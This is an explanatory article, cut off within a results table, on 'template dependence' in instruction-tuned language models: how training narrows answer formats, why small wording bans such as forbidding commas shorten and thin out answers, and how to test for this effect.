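# Template dependence in instruction-tuned language models: how to test for it, explain it and reduce it

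## What template dependence means

Template dependence is a proposed weakness of instruction-tuned language models, the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. These models tend to answer in a few familiar formats, for example a friendly opener followed by a numbered list with bold headings and a summary. According to the hypothesis, training makes the quality of an answer depend on these formats, so a small rule about wording that has no bearing on the question can cause the model to leave out much of the content.

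In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) put questions such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms" to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small, freely downloadable model that Meta released in 2024. The model normally answered at length, with headings and lists. When the researchers added "Do not use any commas in your response" to each question, the model wrote unformatted prose instead, and its average answer fell 57%, from 685 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 297.

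Some of the missing tokens were only formatting, since the asterisks that make text bold and the numbers in a list are tokens too. On a scale of 0 to 4 for the presence of bold text, headers, code blocks and bullet points, the average score fell from 2.3 to 0.4. But the number of different content words also fell, by 41%, which suggests that the answers lost substance too. Explaining gradient descent doesn't require commas, and a human writer under the same rule would probably split some sentences and cover much the same ground.

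### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A comma is usually its own token. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer. The standard term for this process is "autoregressive", which means that each prediction depends on everything before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

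An early token can therefore affect much of the rest of the answer. An opening bold title looks like the start of a document with headings and lists, so tokens that continue such a document become more probable. In an example from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, the first few words already suggest different kinds of text. The unrestricted answer opens with the bold title "Gradient Descent: A Simple Explanation", while an answer under a constraint opens with "Gradient descent is a way to find".

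The comma rule works through the same mechanism. It is a prompt-level ban, an instruction in the request. Because it changes the text that the model continues, it can shift the probability of every token from the first one on, but the model can still produce a comma. In a decoder-level block, the program that picks the tokens sets the comma's probability to zero, and the request stays the same. All the bans in the April 2026 paper are prompt-level.

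Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert notes that a base model might respond to the question "What is the capital of France?" with further questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. He also shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much larger relative of the model in the comma example, completing the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, but instead of stopping there as an answer would, it continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and a convention on new varieties of plants.

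Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model that form. Developers assemble example requests with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss is computed only on the answer tokens, with the request as context. If the example answers are full of bold headings and closing summaries, the model learns to produce those along with the facts.

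In preference training, people, or a second model standing in for them, compare two whole answers to the same request, and the model being trained learns to favour the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a reward model, which scores answers as people would, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style, along with human preferences that are hard to quantify.

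An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and, usually, preference training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes an Instruct version trained with SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. A chat-trained model still continues a sequence of tokens, as a base model does, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library.

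In practice the stages overlap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the developers typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers to a request from their latest chat model, used a reward model to select the best one, and included the selected answers in the SFT data. In later rounds they added instructions to steer the sampled answers towards a desired tone, style or format. So some SFT examples came from earlier versions of the model and had already been filtered for preferred answers. This makes it hard to attribute a formatting habit to one stage.

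### Response templates and chat templates

The word "template" has two meanings in this field, and they are easy to confuse because both concern format.

A response template is a recurring form of answer. Lambert gives an example from the Tülu 3 family, comparing two versions trained from the same base model. The version trained with SFT alone answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" in four plain paragraphs. The version that had also gone through preference training gave similar information in some introductory paragraphs, five numbered points with bold labels, bold headings for applications and challenges with a list under each, and a closing paragraph. This pair of answers illustrates the term but doesn't show how common the change is. A template is a regularity in a model's output that no developer has to write down, and finding one means comparing many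 answers.

A chat template, by contrast, is code that anyone can read. It turns a list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, with markers that show who wrote each message and where it ends. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the markers can differ even between models built on the same base model. A table in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on generating training data, lists the conventions for several common models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct puts the role's name between two header markers, Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's message in a pair of bracketed tags, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses ChatML, which originated at OpenAI.

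In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) use "template" for these role markers and special tokens. They ask whether the markers make a model's answers to open-ended requests more alike, and they call this loss of variety "diversity collapse". Response collapse, the effect in the comma example, is a fall in the length and content of an answer when a request carries a small extra constraint. The two effects may be related, since Yun and colleagues suspect that the markers trigger habits learned in instruction tuning, and a response template could be one of those habits. But the markers alone cannot explain the comma result, because the researchers in that example used the model's chat template both with and without the ban. From here on, "template" on its own means a response template.

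### Three claims in one hypothesis

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues write that instruction tuning teaches "a narrow repertoire of high-quality response templates". When a constraint blocks tokens on which the templates depend, they argue, the model has no other thorough way of answering and drops into a minimal mode, the short, plain answer of the comma example. This explanation contains three claims:

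1. Training leaves the model with few good response formats.
2. Those formats depend on particular tokens.
3. When the tokens are unavailable, the model falls back to a minimal answer although it could do better.

A model can have a narrow range of formats without losing content under a constraint, and it can lose content without having a narrow range. For example, a model that answers every question with a numbered list has few formats, but a ban on commas need not hurt its answers, because a list can be written without them. A narrow range of formats predicts monotonous answers but does not by itself predict thin ones.

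Dependence on particular tokens is plausible for the colon, which appears in headings such as "Step 1:". It is less plausible for the word "the", which plays no part in the layout, or for the semicolon, which many answers never contain. If banning a character shortens an answer just as much when the usual answer didn't contain it, the loss of the character can hardly be the cause, and the instruction itself is a more likely one. A model might have learned from its training examples that fussy rules about wording go with short, plain replies. It would then give thin answers under a comma ban even if it didn't depend on commas.

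The claim about falling back requires that the model give a minimal answer and that it be able to give a fuller one that follows the rule. The second part is harder to establish. If the model cannot write long passages without commas, a short answer may be the best it can do. The paper is not entirely consistent on this point. It states in one place that the model lacks an alternative strategy for a thorough answer, but it concludes that the model's knowledge and capability are intact and that planning has failed. The two statements are compatible if the model can write a full, comma-free answer with some help but does not arrive at one from the question and the ban alone. Experiments are needed to test this, because the length of the answers does not show what the model could do with help.

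The authors report thinner answers in seven instruction-tuned models, and this finding is well documented. Template dependence is their explanation for it, which is open to dispute.

### Why a compliant answer can still be a bad one

Response collapse is a different fault from ignoring an instruction. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues automatically checked 120 answers per ban for compliance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the comma ban in 99.2% of its answers and averaged 93.7% across all eight bans in the study. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 95.6%. With so few violations, failure to follow the bans cannot account for the short answers.

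The exception was Llama under the colon ban, where only 65.8% of answers complied. The model often kept writing headings with colons, which the paper counts as further evidence of template dependence. This suggests that the colon is firmly part of the model's usual format. It fits the claim about falling back less well, because in those answers the model kept its familiar heading and broke the ban.

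Standard tests can miss this problem. Benchmarks for instruction following, such as IFEval, measure how often a model satisfies constraints that a program can check, so if the constraint is to avoid commas, a skimpy answer without commas passes. Tests of general quality that let the model choose its own format don't measure how well it answers when that format is restricted. A model could score well on both kinds of test and still serve users poorly once an operator adds its own rules.

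Operators do add such rules, though hardly any of them forbid commas. The paper examines four that a company might plausibly impose:

- a strictly professional tone, to suit a brand;
- no conversational opener, for efficiency when software consumes the answer;
- hedged wording in place of definite claims, for legal reasons;
- plain language, for a general audience.

The paper compares the comma ban with a stress test in structural engineering. Nobody drives a 100-ton truck over a footbridge, but a collapse under that load would reveal something about the bridge. The comparison holds only if everyday rules remove content from answers in the same way as the artificial bans, which needs separate evidence. The paper acknowledges that the plain-language rule is harder to interpret, because a user who asks for simple words and no jargon has asked for some of the simplification that follows. The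 other three rules don't specify how much an answer should cover, so a large loss of content under any of them would be harder to justify. It would also be hard to notice, because an operator who sees only the constrained answer sees fluent, relevant text and has no fuller version to compare it with.

To decide whether a particular model has this weakness, it helps to start with how training could narrow its formats, because that indicates which words and characters are worth forbidding in the test. The scoring then has to separate lost content from lost length. If the loss is real, the next step is to find out whether the model cannot write a full answer under the ban or can but doesn't. Comparing it with the base model can then help show whether instruction tuning is responsible. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small, downloadable models, so anyone choosing a remedy should first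 look separately at what is known about deployed systems. All of this is needed to judge how much of the three-part hypothesis the evidence supports.

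## How training narrows the formats a model uses

A base model can continue a question in many formats because its training text includes essays, manuals, forum replies and lists. Instruction tuning changes the probability of each format, and SFT and preference training do this in different ways.

### Supervised fine-tuning copies the mix in its examples

Take a request x and an example answer y made up of T tokens. The SFT loss for this pair is

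L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the example answer. The loss is small when that probability is high at every step. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over the examples.

The average training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 90% of the example answers to explanatory questions open with a bold title and 10% with plain prose, the model minimises its loss by giving the bold title a probability of 90%. Its answers will then mostly share the format that is most common in the examples. The loss has no term for whether a format suits the question, and an asterisk counts as much as a word that carries a fact. A layout can also recur in thousands of examples while a given fact occurs in only a handful, so the model gets far more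 practice at the layout.

Sampling can make a model's most likely format even more frequent. Many programs apply a temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives the bold title a probability of 90% and the plain opening 10%, a temperature of 0.6 raises the bold title to 97.5%. Programs often also apply a top-p cut, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach some threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the plain opening would then never appear, because the bold title reaches the threshold alone.

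SFT doesn't have to narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs were sometimes more alike than the target text, which researchers call mode collapse, and sometimes more varied, depending on the model and the dataset. Fine-tuning could bring the variety closer to the target in both cases. We would expect this from the loss, and it suggests checking the training examples first when a fine-tuned model is narrow. A reward model selected many of Llama 3's examples. If it gave one format higher scores, those examples would have been fairly uniform before SFT began.

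### Preference training multiplies small advantages

Preference training usually starts from the SFT model, which then serves as the reference model, π_ref. The objective, as Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) state it in *A Long Way to Go*, is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the notation used here, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving.

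For a single request, this problem has an exact solution. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can bring no gain, so the quantity r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the optimum:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

DPO relies on the same solution.

An answer's odds grow exponentially with its reward advantage divided by β. An advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, when β is 0.1, and by e⁴, or about 55, when β is 0.05.

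The table below illustrates the formula with invented numbers for three formats.

| Format | Probability before | Reward | Probability after, β = 0.1 | Probability after, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Essay | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Short paragraph | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.00003 |

The essay starts as the most common format, and its reward is only slightly lower than the list's. Its probability still falls below a fifth at β = 0.1 and almost to zero at β = 0.05. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the model to use the preferred format almost every time.

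### What should happen when the list is unavailable

If we remove the list at β = 0.1 and rescale the remaining probabilities, the essay gets about 98% and the short paragraph about 2%. At β = 0.05 the essay gets 99.9%, so stronger concentration makes the short paragraph even less likely to replace the list. This happens because the training that favoured the list over the essay also favoured the essay over the short paragraph.

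If concentration were the only cause, we would therefore expect the model to fall back on its next-best full answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did switch to prose when commas were banned, as the formula would suggest, but its answers also contained less, so concentration alone does not explain minimal mode.

The ban may also rule out the essay, since ordinary essays contain commas. The relevant comparison is then between a comma-free essay and a comma-free short paragraph. In the example, the essay's reward advantage of 0.3 multiplies its relative probability by about 20 at β = 0.1. If comma-free short paragraphs were more than 20 times as probable as comma-free essays under the reference model, the short paragraph would still be more likely after training. This could easily happen in ordinary text, because every extra sentence is another chance for a comma. But a prompt-level ban also makes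 each sentence more likely to avoid commas, which reduces the disadvantage of long answers. Rarity also poorly explains any shortening under a semicolon ban, since many long texts have no semicolons.

Another possibility is that the instruction changes the starting probabilities. The formula applies to each request separately, and adding a comma ban to a question makes it a different request. If the SFT examples paired fussy rules with brief replies, the reference model might already favour a short paragraph. With the rewards from the example, the reference model would have to give the short paragraph a probability of about 95% for the two formats to be equally likely after preference training. The required probability could be lower in practice, because preference training may have included few such requests, and a reward advantage learned on ordinary requests may not carry over to unusual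 ones.

A developer who measures only how often a model uses lists cannot tell whether it would write a good essay or a thin paragraph without them.

### Why lists and long answers earn high rewards

In the invented example, the list had the highest reward by assumption. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested whether actual judges favour such formats. For each pattern, such as bold text, they took answers that contained it and removed it to make 200 otherwise identical pairs. An unbiased judge would prefer the version with the pattern about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred it in 89.5% of the pairs for bold text, 75.75% for lists and 88.75% for affirmative phrasing, with ties counted as half a win.

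Other judges had quite different preferences. ArmoRM, an open reward model that scores several qualities separately, preferred responses with bold text in 98% of comparisons but responses with lists in only 50.5%. Zephyr, a DPO-trained model, favoured neither. A developer's choice of judge could therefore affect which formats a model learns.

The evidence on human raters is weaker. In almost 50,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Users also tended to prefer answers with bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. These comparisons don't hold the content fixed, and an answer with a list may also have better content, so some of this preference could be reasonable.

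Zhang and colleagues then showed that a small amount of data can create a bias. They trained a reward model on preference pairs after removing every example that contained the patterns, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Since these pairs differed only in format, the results are good evidence that biased preference data causes format bias in reward models.

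The bias carried over to models trained with these reward models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used bold text and lists heavily, and DPO increased its use of both, even with the reward model whose training data had none of the patterns. In a second experiment, which started from a model that used less formatting, online methods amplified the patterns more than ordinary DPO did. Online methods score new answers that the model generates during training. The authors argue that adding a list is easier than improving the content, so a model that tries many answers soon learns the easier way to raise its score.

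Length is an older example of the same problem. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF method. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human ratings, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27% for a set of synthetic conversations and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange.

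They also replaced the reward model with a rule that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. In simulated comparisons against the SFT model on WebGPT, the model trained with this rule won 56% of the time, and the model trained with the learned reward model won 58%. On the synthetic conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. Other language models judged the comparisons, and they may favour long answers. But the model trained with the length rule also beat a baseline that picked the longest of eight SFT answers, even though its answers were shorter, so the training had changed more than length.

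This bias makes minimal mode harder to explain. A reward model that favours long answers should push a model away from short ones, and a rule about commas shouldn't reverse that. Unless preference training treated constrained requests differently, something other than the reward for length probably causes the short answers.

Raters may also prefer text simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this "typicality bias" is a major cause of mode collapse, and that it lies in the preference data rather than in the training algorithm. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct answers. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove the bias, because a reward model that predicted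 the ratings perfectly would reproduce it.

The formula shows what such a bias would do. Suppose the reward is the answer's quality plus α·log π_ref(y|x), a bonus for being typical. The optimum becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality/β)

If α equals β, training squares the starting probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In the example, with all three formats equal in quality, the essay would rise from 50% to 66% because it was the most common format at the start. A typicality bias strengthens whichever format is already common, while a bias towards lists favours lists however common they were at the start. After SFT on examples full of lists, both biases would favour lists.

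### How narrow the answers become

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure narrowness with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

B(x) = exp(H(Y|x)/N)

H(Y|x) is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the model's answer to prompt x, and N is the answer's length in tokens. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4. The researchers estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled answers per prompt. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks such as exam questions, news and stories.

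Instruction tuning typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. The drop could be much larger at the beginning of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion equally likely openings, and the instruction-tuned model would have about six.

The branching factor usually falls further as an answer goes on. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and instruction-tuned models, the branching factor jumped after the random tokens and then fell again. The later fall therefore comes mostly from the model continuing its own text. Instruction tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper.

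The experiment also shows that surprising text can widen a model's choices again. In one of the tasks, Cognac, the prompts ban certain words. The researchers varied the number of banned words and found that a more complex prompt could raise the branching factor. They suggest that models have difficulty processing negated constraints. If a ban simply switched a model to one well-practised minimal reply, the branching factor would more likely fall. This is only a hint, because the branching factor doesn't measure how much an answer covers, and a model could be uncertain about its wording while reliably giving short answers.

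Yun and colleagues examined how much the chat template contributes by comparing the full template with the bare instruction in five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks. For the commonsense and story tasks, they generated ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For three open-ended tasks, such as inventing a news item, they generated 1,024 answers and measured the spread of topics.

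The bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Some differences were large. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's diversity score on one story task doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38. The full template gave more variety in the other four combinations, which were Llama on CommonGen (writing a sentence using given concepts), Tülu 3 on travel recommendations, and Qwen2.5 on both news and book recommendations. The authors call the bare instruction's advantage consistent, which slightly overstates the result.

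The researchers then tested two formats between the full template and the bare instruction on three of the models. One replaced the special tokens with meaningless ones but kept the layout, and the other kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Removing the special tokens made the answers somewhat more varied, but with the plain role words they were still much less varied than with the bare instruction. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with and without role markers. The version trained without them gave more varied answers on eight of the nine tasks, so the example answers in the training data don't account for all of the narrowing.

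The fine-tuned model's answers were more varied with the bare instruction than with the full template, but a reward model gave them lower scores on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The reward model may be biased towards familiar formats, but some of the extra variety probably also came from poor answers. The experiment shows that a few markers can trigger habits learned in training. It doesn't show what happens when a rule then forbids part of the habit.

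An older study, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the idea that answers depend on particular pieces of text. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from base models and from models trained with RLHF. They used genetic sequence alignment software to line up the answers and look for "anchor spans", which they defined as stretches of at least 30 characters that occurred in the same place in at least 20% of the answers. In one example, RLHF-trained Llama 2 70B repeated several long anchor spans word for word and in the same order, with freer text between them, while the base model's answers to the same prompt had none.

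When the researchers sampled the base models more conservatively to make overall variety similar, the RLHF models still repeated far more long phrases. The variety of the sampling therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt. The answers overlapped most near the beginning and the end.

Li and colleagues interpret anchor spans as an "implicit blueprint" that makes the rest of a long answer easier to predict. If so, banning an anchor might disrupt the answer's plan as well as its wording. They also found that RLHF models made very certain predictions when continuing their own text, but slightly less certain ones than base models on text written by people. Banning a model's usual phrases could likewise make its predictions less certain. But the researchers never banned an anchor span, so their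 results don't show whether the model could organize the answer another way. A test designer could use their method to choose what to ban, by sampling many answers and picking a phrase that keeps recurring.

Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that models are so fragile. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, had the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B complete a sentence about the computer scientist Grace Hopper 200 times each. The chat model's completions formed a few tight clusters. When he disrupted a completion partway through, the chat model returned to one of its usual answers. He compares these answers to the attractor states of a dynamical system. The result shows that a strong habit can sometimes make a model's answer more robust, but it doesn't refute template dependence, because a single disturbance is easier to recover from than a rule that applies to every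 sentence.

### Where in training the variety disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions of Olmo 3. Olmo 3 suits this question because its developers released the model after each training stage. Its Think line writes out its reasoning before answering, while its Instruct line answers directly. Its RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how different the answers were in meaning. The table gives each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

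| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up almost equally narrow but lose their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. Two models wrote all of Think's SFT examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT also started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so Instruct's 38% loss of diversity is a partial recovery. Training on the broader examples restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. This fits the prediction from the SFT loss function that more varied examples should give more varied answers. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data variety, because the two sets of examples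 differed in other ways and Instruct had an extra round of training.

A model can lose diversity without losing anything useful, since some of the variation in a base model's answers comes from wrong ones. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers separated the disappearance of wrong answers from the narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost diversity on IFEval but only 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

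These figures are about meaning, so layout needs a separate measure. Think's stories used a wider range of word sequences than the base model's but became more alike in content. A model might do the reverse and put different content into the same headings and lists. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p cut of 0.95, as in the earlier example, and these settings can hide a less common format that the model can still produce.

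Yang and colleagues also compared training stages by measuring the branching factor on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. Together with the Olmo 3 results, this makes it unlikely that the same stage is always the main cause.

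They also examined models from another training project, in which SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35 and either DPO or PPO reduced it further to 2.17. Iterative DPO, an online version that repeatedly collects new answers, preserved more variety. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues found that iterative DPO increased bold text and lists more than ordinary DPO did. These results can both be right, because a model may use a list nearly every time and still have many ways of wording each item, which keeps the branching factor up while the range of layouts shrinks. Tests for template dependence should therefore also count formats directly.

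### Formats that pretraining already supplied

Instruction tuning may select existing formats more than it creates new ones. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) reports that 75% of the recurring grammatical patterns, or templates, found in the output of OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo family, also appeared in its pretraining data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The templates also tended to be very frequent in the pretraining data, with a median frequency rank of about 338, against 9,651 for the other sequences.

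This is evidence against the view that fine-tuning creates a model's stock phrases from nothing. It applies less to response templates, which cover a whole answer rather than the few words of a grammatical pattern. Fine-tuning can also make a pattern much more frequent even if it was already common in pretraining data.

Yang and colleagues make a similar claim about whole answers. They propose that instruction tuning steers a model towards stylistic words such as "Sure", which lead to a narrow range of predictable continuations that the base model could already produce. To test this, they let the base version of Llama-3-70B write most of each answer. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word whenever the base model's most probable next token had a low probability. Most of the supplied words came early in the answer, and the branching factor soon dropped.

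The result supports the idea that a base model can keep to a narrow range of continuations once something steers it there. But part of the drop may come from the procedure, because the smaller model intervened exactly where the base model was least certain. The result also doesn't show that instruction tuning works only in this way, since different processes can produce similar text. If the idea is right, an opener such as "Sure" is a natural candidate for a ban, because the rest of the answer might depend more on it than on a comma.

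The most controlled evidence on how training selects a format comes from mathematics. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of datasets, so they knew every format the models had seen. The mixtures included TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, whose solutions are code in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2, whose solutions are in ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on format, yet the models converged on one format almost every time. In a model with 150 million parameters, TinyGSM's style became dominant during the first pass through the training questions.

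The models did not always settle on the format that was most common at the start. In one model, 62% of the answers initially followed the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% followed the TinyGSM format, but the model settled on TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the initial shares stayed similar and the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though answers in that format had been less accurate at the start. This second model ended up less accurate than the first. The final format also depended on model size, as models with a billion parameters tended to settle on ordinary language, while the 150-million-parameter model trained on the same mixture settled on code.

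A higher penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some answers in a second format, as the formula for the optimum would suggest. But the formula doesn't explain why almost all answers ended up in one format. Two correct answers to the same question have the same reward here, so at the optimum they should keep the relative odds they had in the starting model, whatever their format. The model probably converged because it doesn't learn each question separately, so an update that favours a format on one question also favours it on others.

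Real training could leave the essay with much less than the 18% it had in the earlier example when the list became unavailable. The model would also get little further training on essays once it stopped writing them, so its second-best format might be worse than the formula assumes. This would help explain why a model might give a thin answer under a ban even if its knowledge was intact. Zhao and colleagues didn't impose any bans, and their models were tiny and solved only mathematical problems, so this remains a conjecture for chat models.

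## Running the test: forbidding a word or character in the prompt

The comma ban is one of eight that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested. Their method requires no access to the model's internals, so anyone who can send requests to a model can repeat it.

### Questions, bans and settings

The test set has 40 questions, ten in each of four categories:

- explanation, such as "How does encryption work to keep data secure?";
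- advice, such as "How can I improve my public speaking skills?";
- comparison, such as "Compare Python and JavaScript as programming languages";
- technical description, such as "Describe the process of DNA replication in cells".

The test uses questions that call for several paragraphs and benefit from headings and lists. Long answers make the effect easier to detect, since a one-line answer has little content to lose. The results therefore describe long explanatory answers, which are only part of what people ask of a chatbot.

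The model receives each question in nine versions, one unchanged and eight that each add a different ban. Three bans each forbid one punctuation mark (the comma, the colon or the semicolon), with wording such as "Do not use any semicolons in your response." A fourth forbids the word "the", and a fifth forbids the linking words "however", "therefore", "moreover", "furthermore" and "additionally". A sixth forbids bullet points, numbered lists and dashes used to make lists. The last two combine the comma ban with either the colon ban or the list ban.

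The bullet ban is harder to compare with the bans on single characters and words because only the bullet ban includes an instruction about what to write instead: "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs."

The researchers sampled three answers to each version at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, which gives 1,080 answers per model, but collected only one answer to each version from GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model. They limited every answer to 1,024 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's usual answers averaged about two thirds of that, so some of the longest may have been cut off, which would make the measured loss too small. Anyone repeating the test could raise the limit, or at least count how many answers reach it.

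A program then checks compliance by searching each answer for the banned item. Finally, a judge model sees the constrained and unconstrained answers side by side, in random order, and rates the comprehensiveness of each from 1 to 10. The two main results are

comprehensiveness change = (constrained average − unconstrained average) / unconstrained average

and the baseline win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge rates the unconstrained answer as more comprehensive. With GPT-4o as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 8.89 without a ban and 6.59 with one, a change of −25.9%. How far such ratings can be trusted is the subject of the next section.

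The researchers sampled three answers to each version, but the judge compared only one pair per question and ban, for a total of 40 pairs per ban and 320 per model. With 40 pairs, a judge with no preference would often produce a win rate anywhere between about 35% and 65%. Pooling the eight bans helps, but the 320 pairs come from the same 40 questions, so they are not independent. Judging all three samples would take little extra work and would show how much the result varies from one answer to the next.

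### How much each model loses

In one published example of a severe loss, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct normally explained vaccines in 402 words, with seven numbered steps and bold headings. One step described how dendritic cells capture and process the foreign material. When told not to use the word "the", the model complied but wrote a single paragraph of 55 words. It still mentioned weakened microorganisms, antibodies and a quicker response to later infection, but left out the dendritic cells and the step-by-step account.

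The table gives the results for the four instruction-tuned models in the paper's first version, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Average without a ban | Average with a ban | Comprehensiveness change | Baseline win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 8.28 | 6.84 | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.89 | 6.59 | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.97 | 6.19 | −31.0% | 99.1% |
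| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.97 | 4.66 | −48.1% | 99.7% |

The second version covers seven instruction-tuned models from five families, and the three additional models fall between Mistral and Qwen. One of the three, Llama-3.3-70B, lost more than Llama-3.1-8B although it is almost nine times as large. The authors conclude that training a larger model doesn't fix the problem. That seems right as a warning, but the two Llama models come from different releases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

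The authors also suggest that models with better unconstrained answers lose more. The four models above support this only weakly. Mistral has both the lowest starting score and the smallest loss, but the other three start within 0.08 points of one another and lose between 26% and 48%.

The abstract reports losses of 14% to 48%, but this range combines results from two judges. The 14% is GPT-4o-mini's score for Mistral, and the 48% is GPT-4o's score for Qwen. The range is 17% to 48% with GPT-4o alone, and 14% to 40% with GPT-4o-mini on the three small downloadable models. Each of these three models had a larger loss under GPT-4o, but their order was the same under both judges.

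The loss affects more than one kind of question. In GPT-4o-mini's ratings, Llama lost between 20.5% and 26.7% in every category, and Qwen between 36.6% and 41.5%. Mistral's losses were less even, at 7.7% on advice and 18.0% on explanation.

### Which bans cost the most

The next table splits the same comparisons by ban, again with GPT-4o as the judge. Each figure is the change in comprehensiveness over 40 pairs.

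| Banned item | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | −31.0% | −71.0% | −23.5% | −42.1% |
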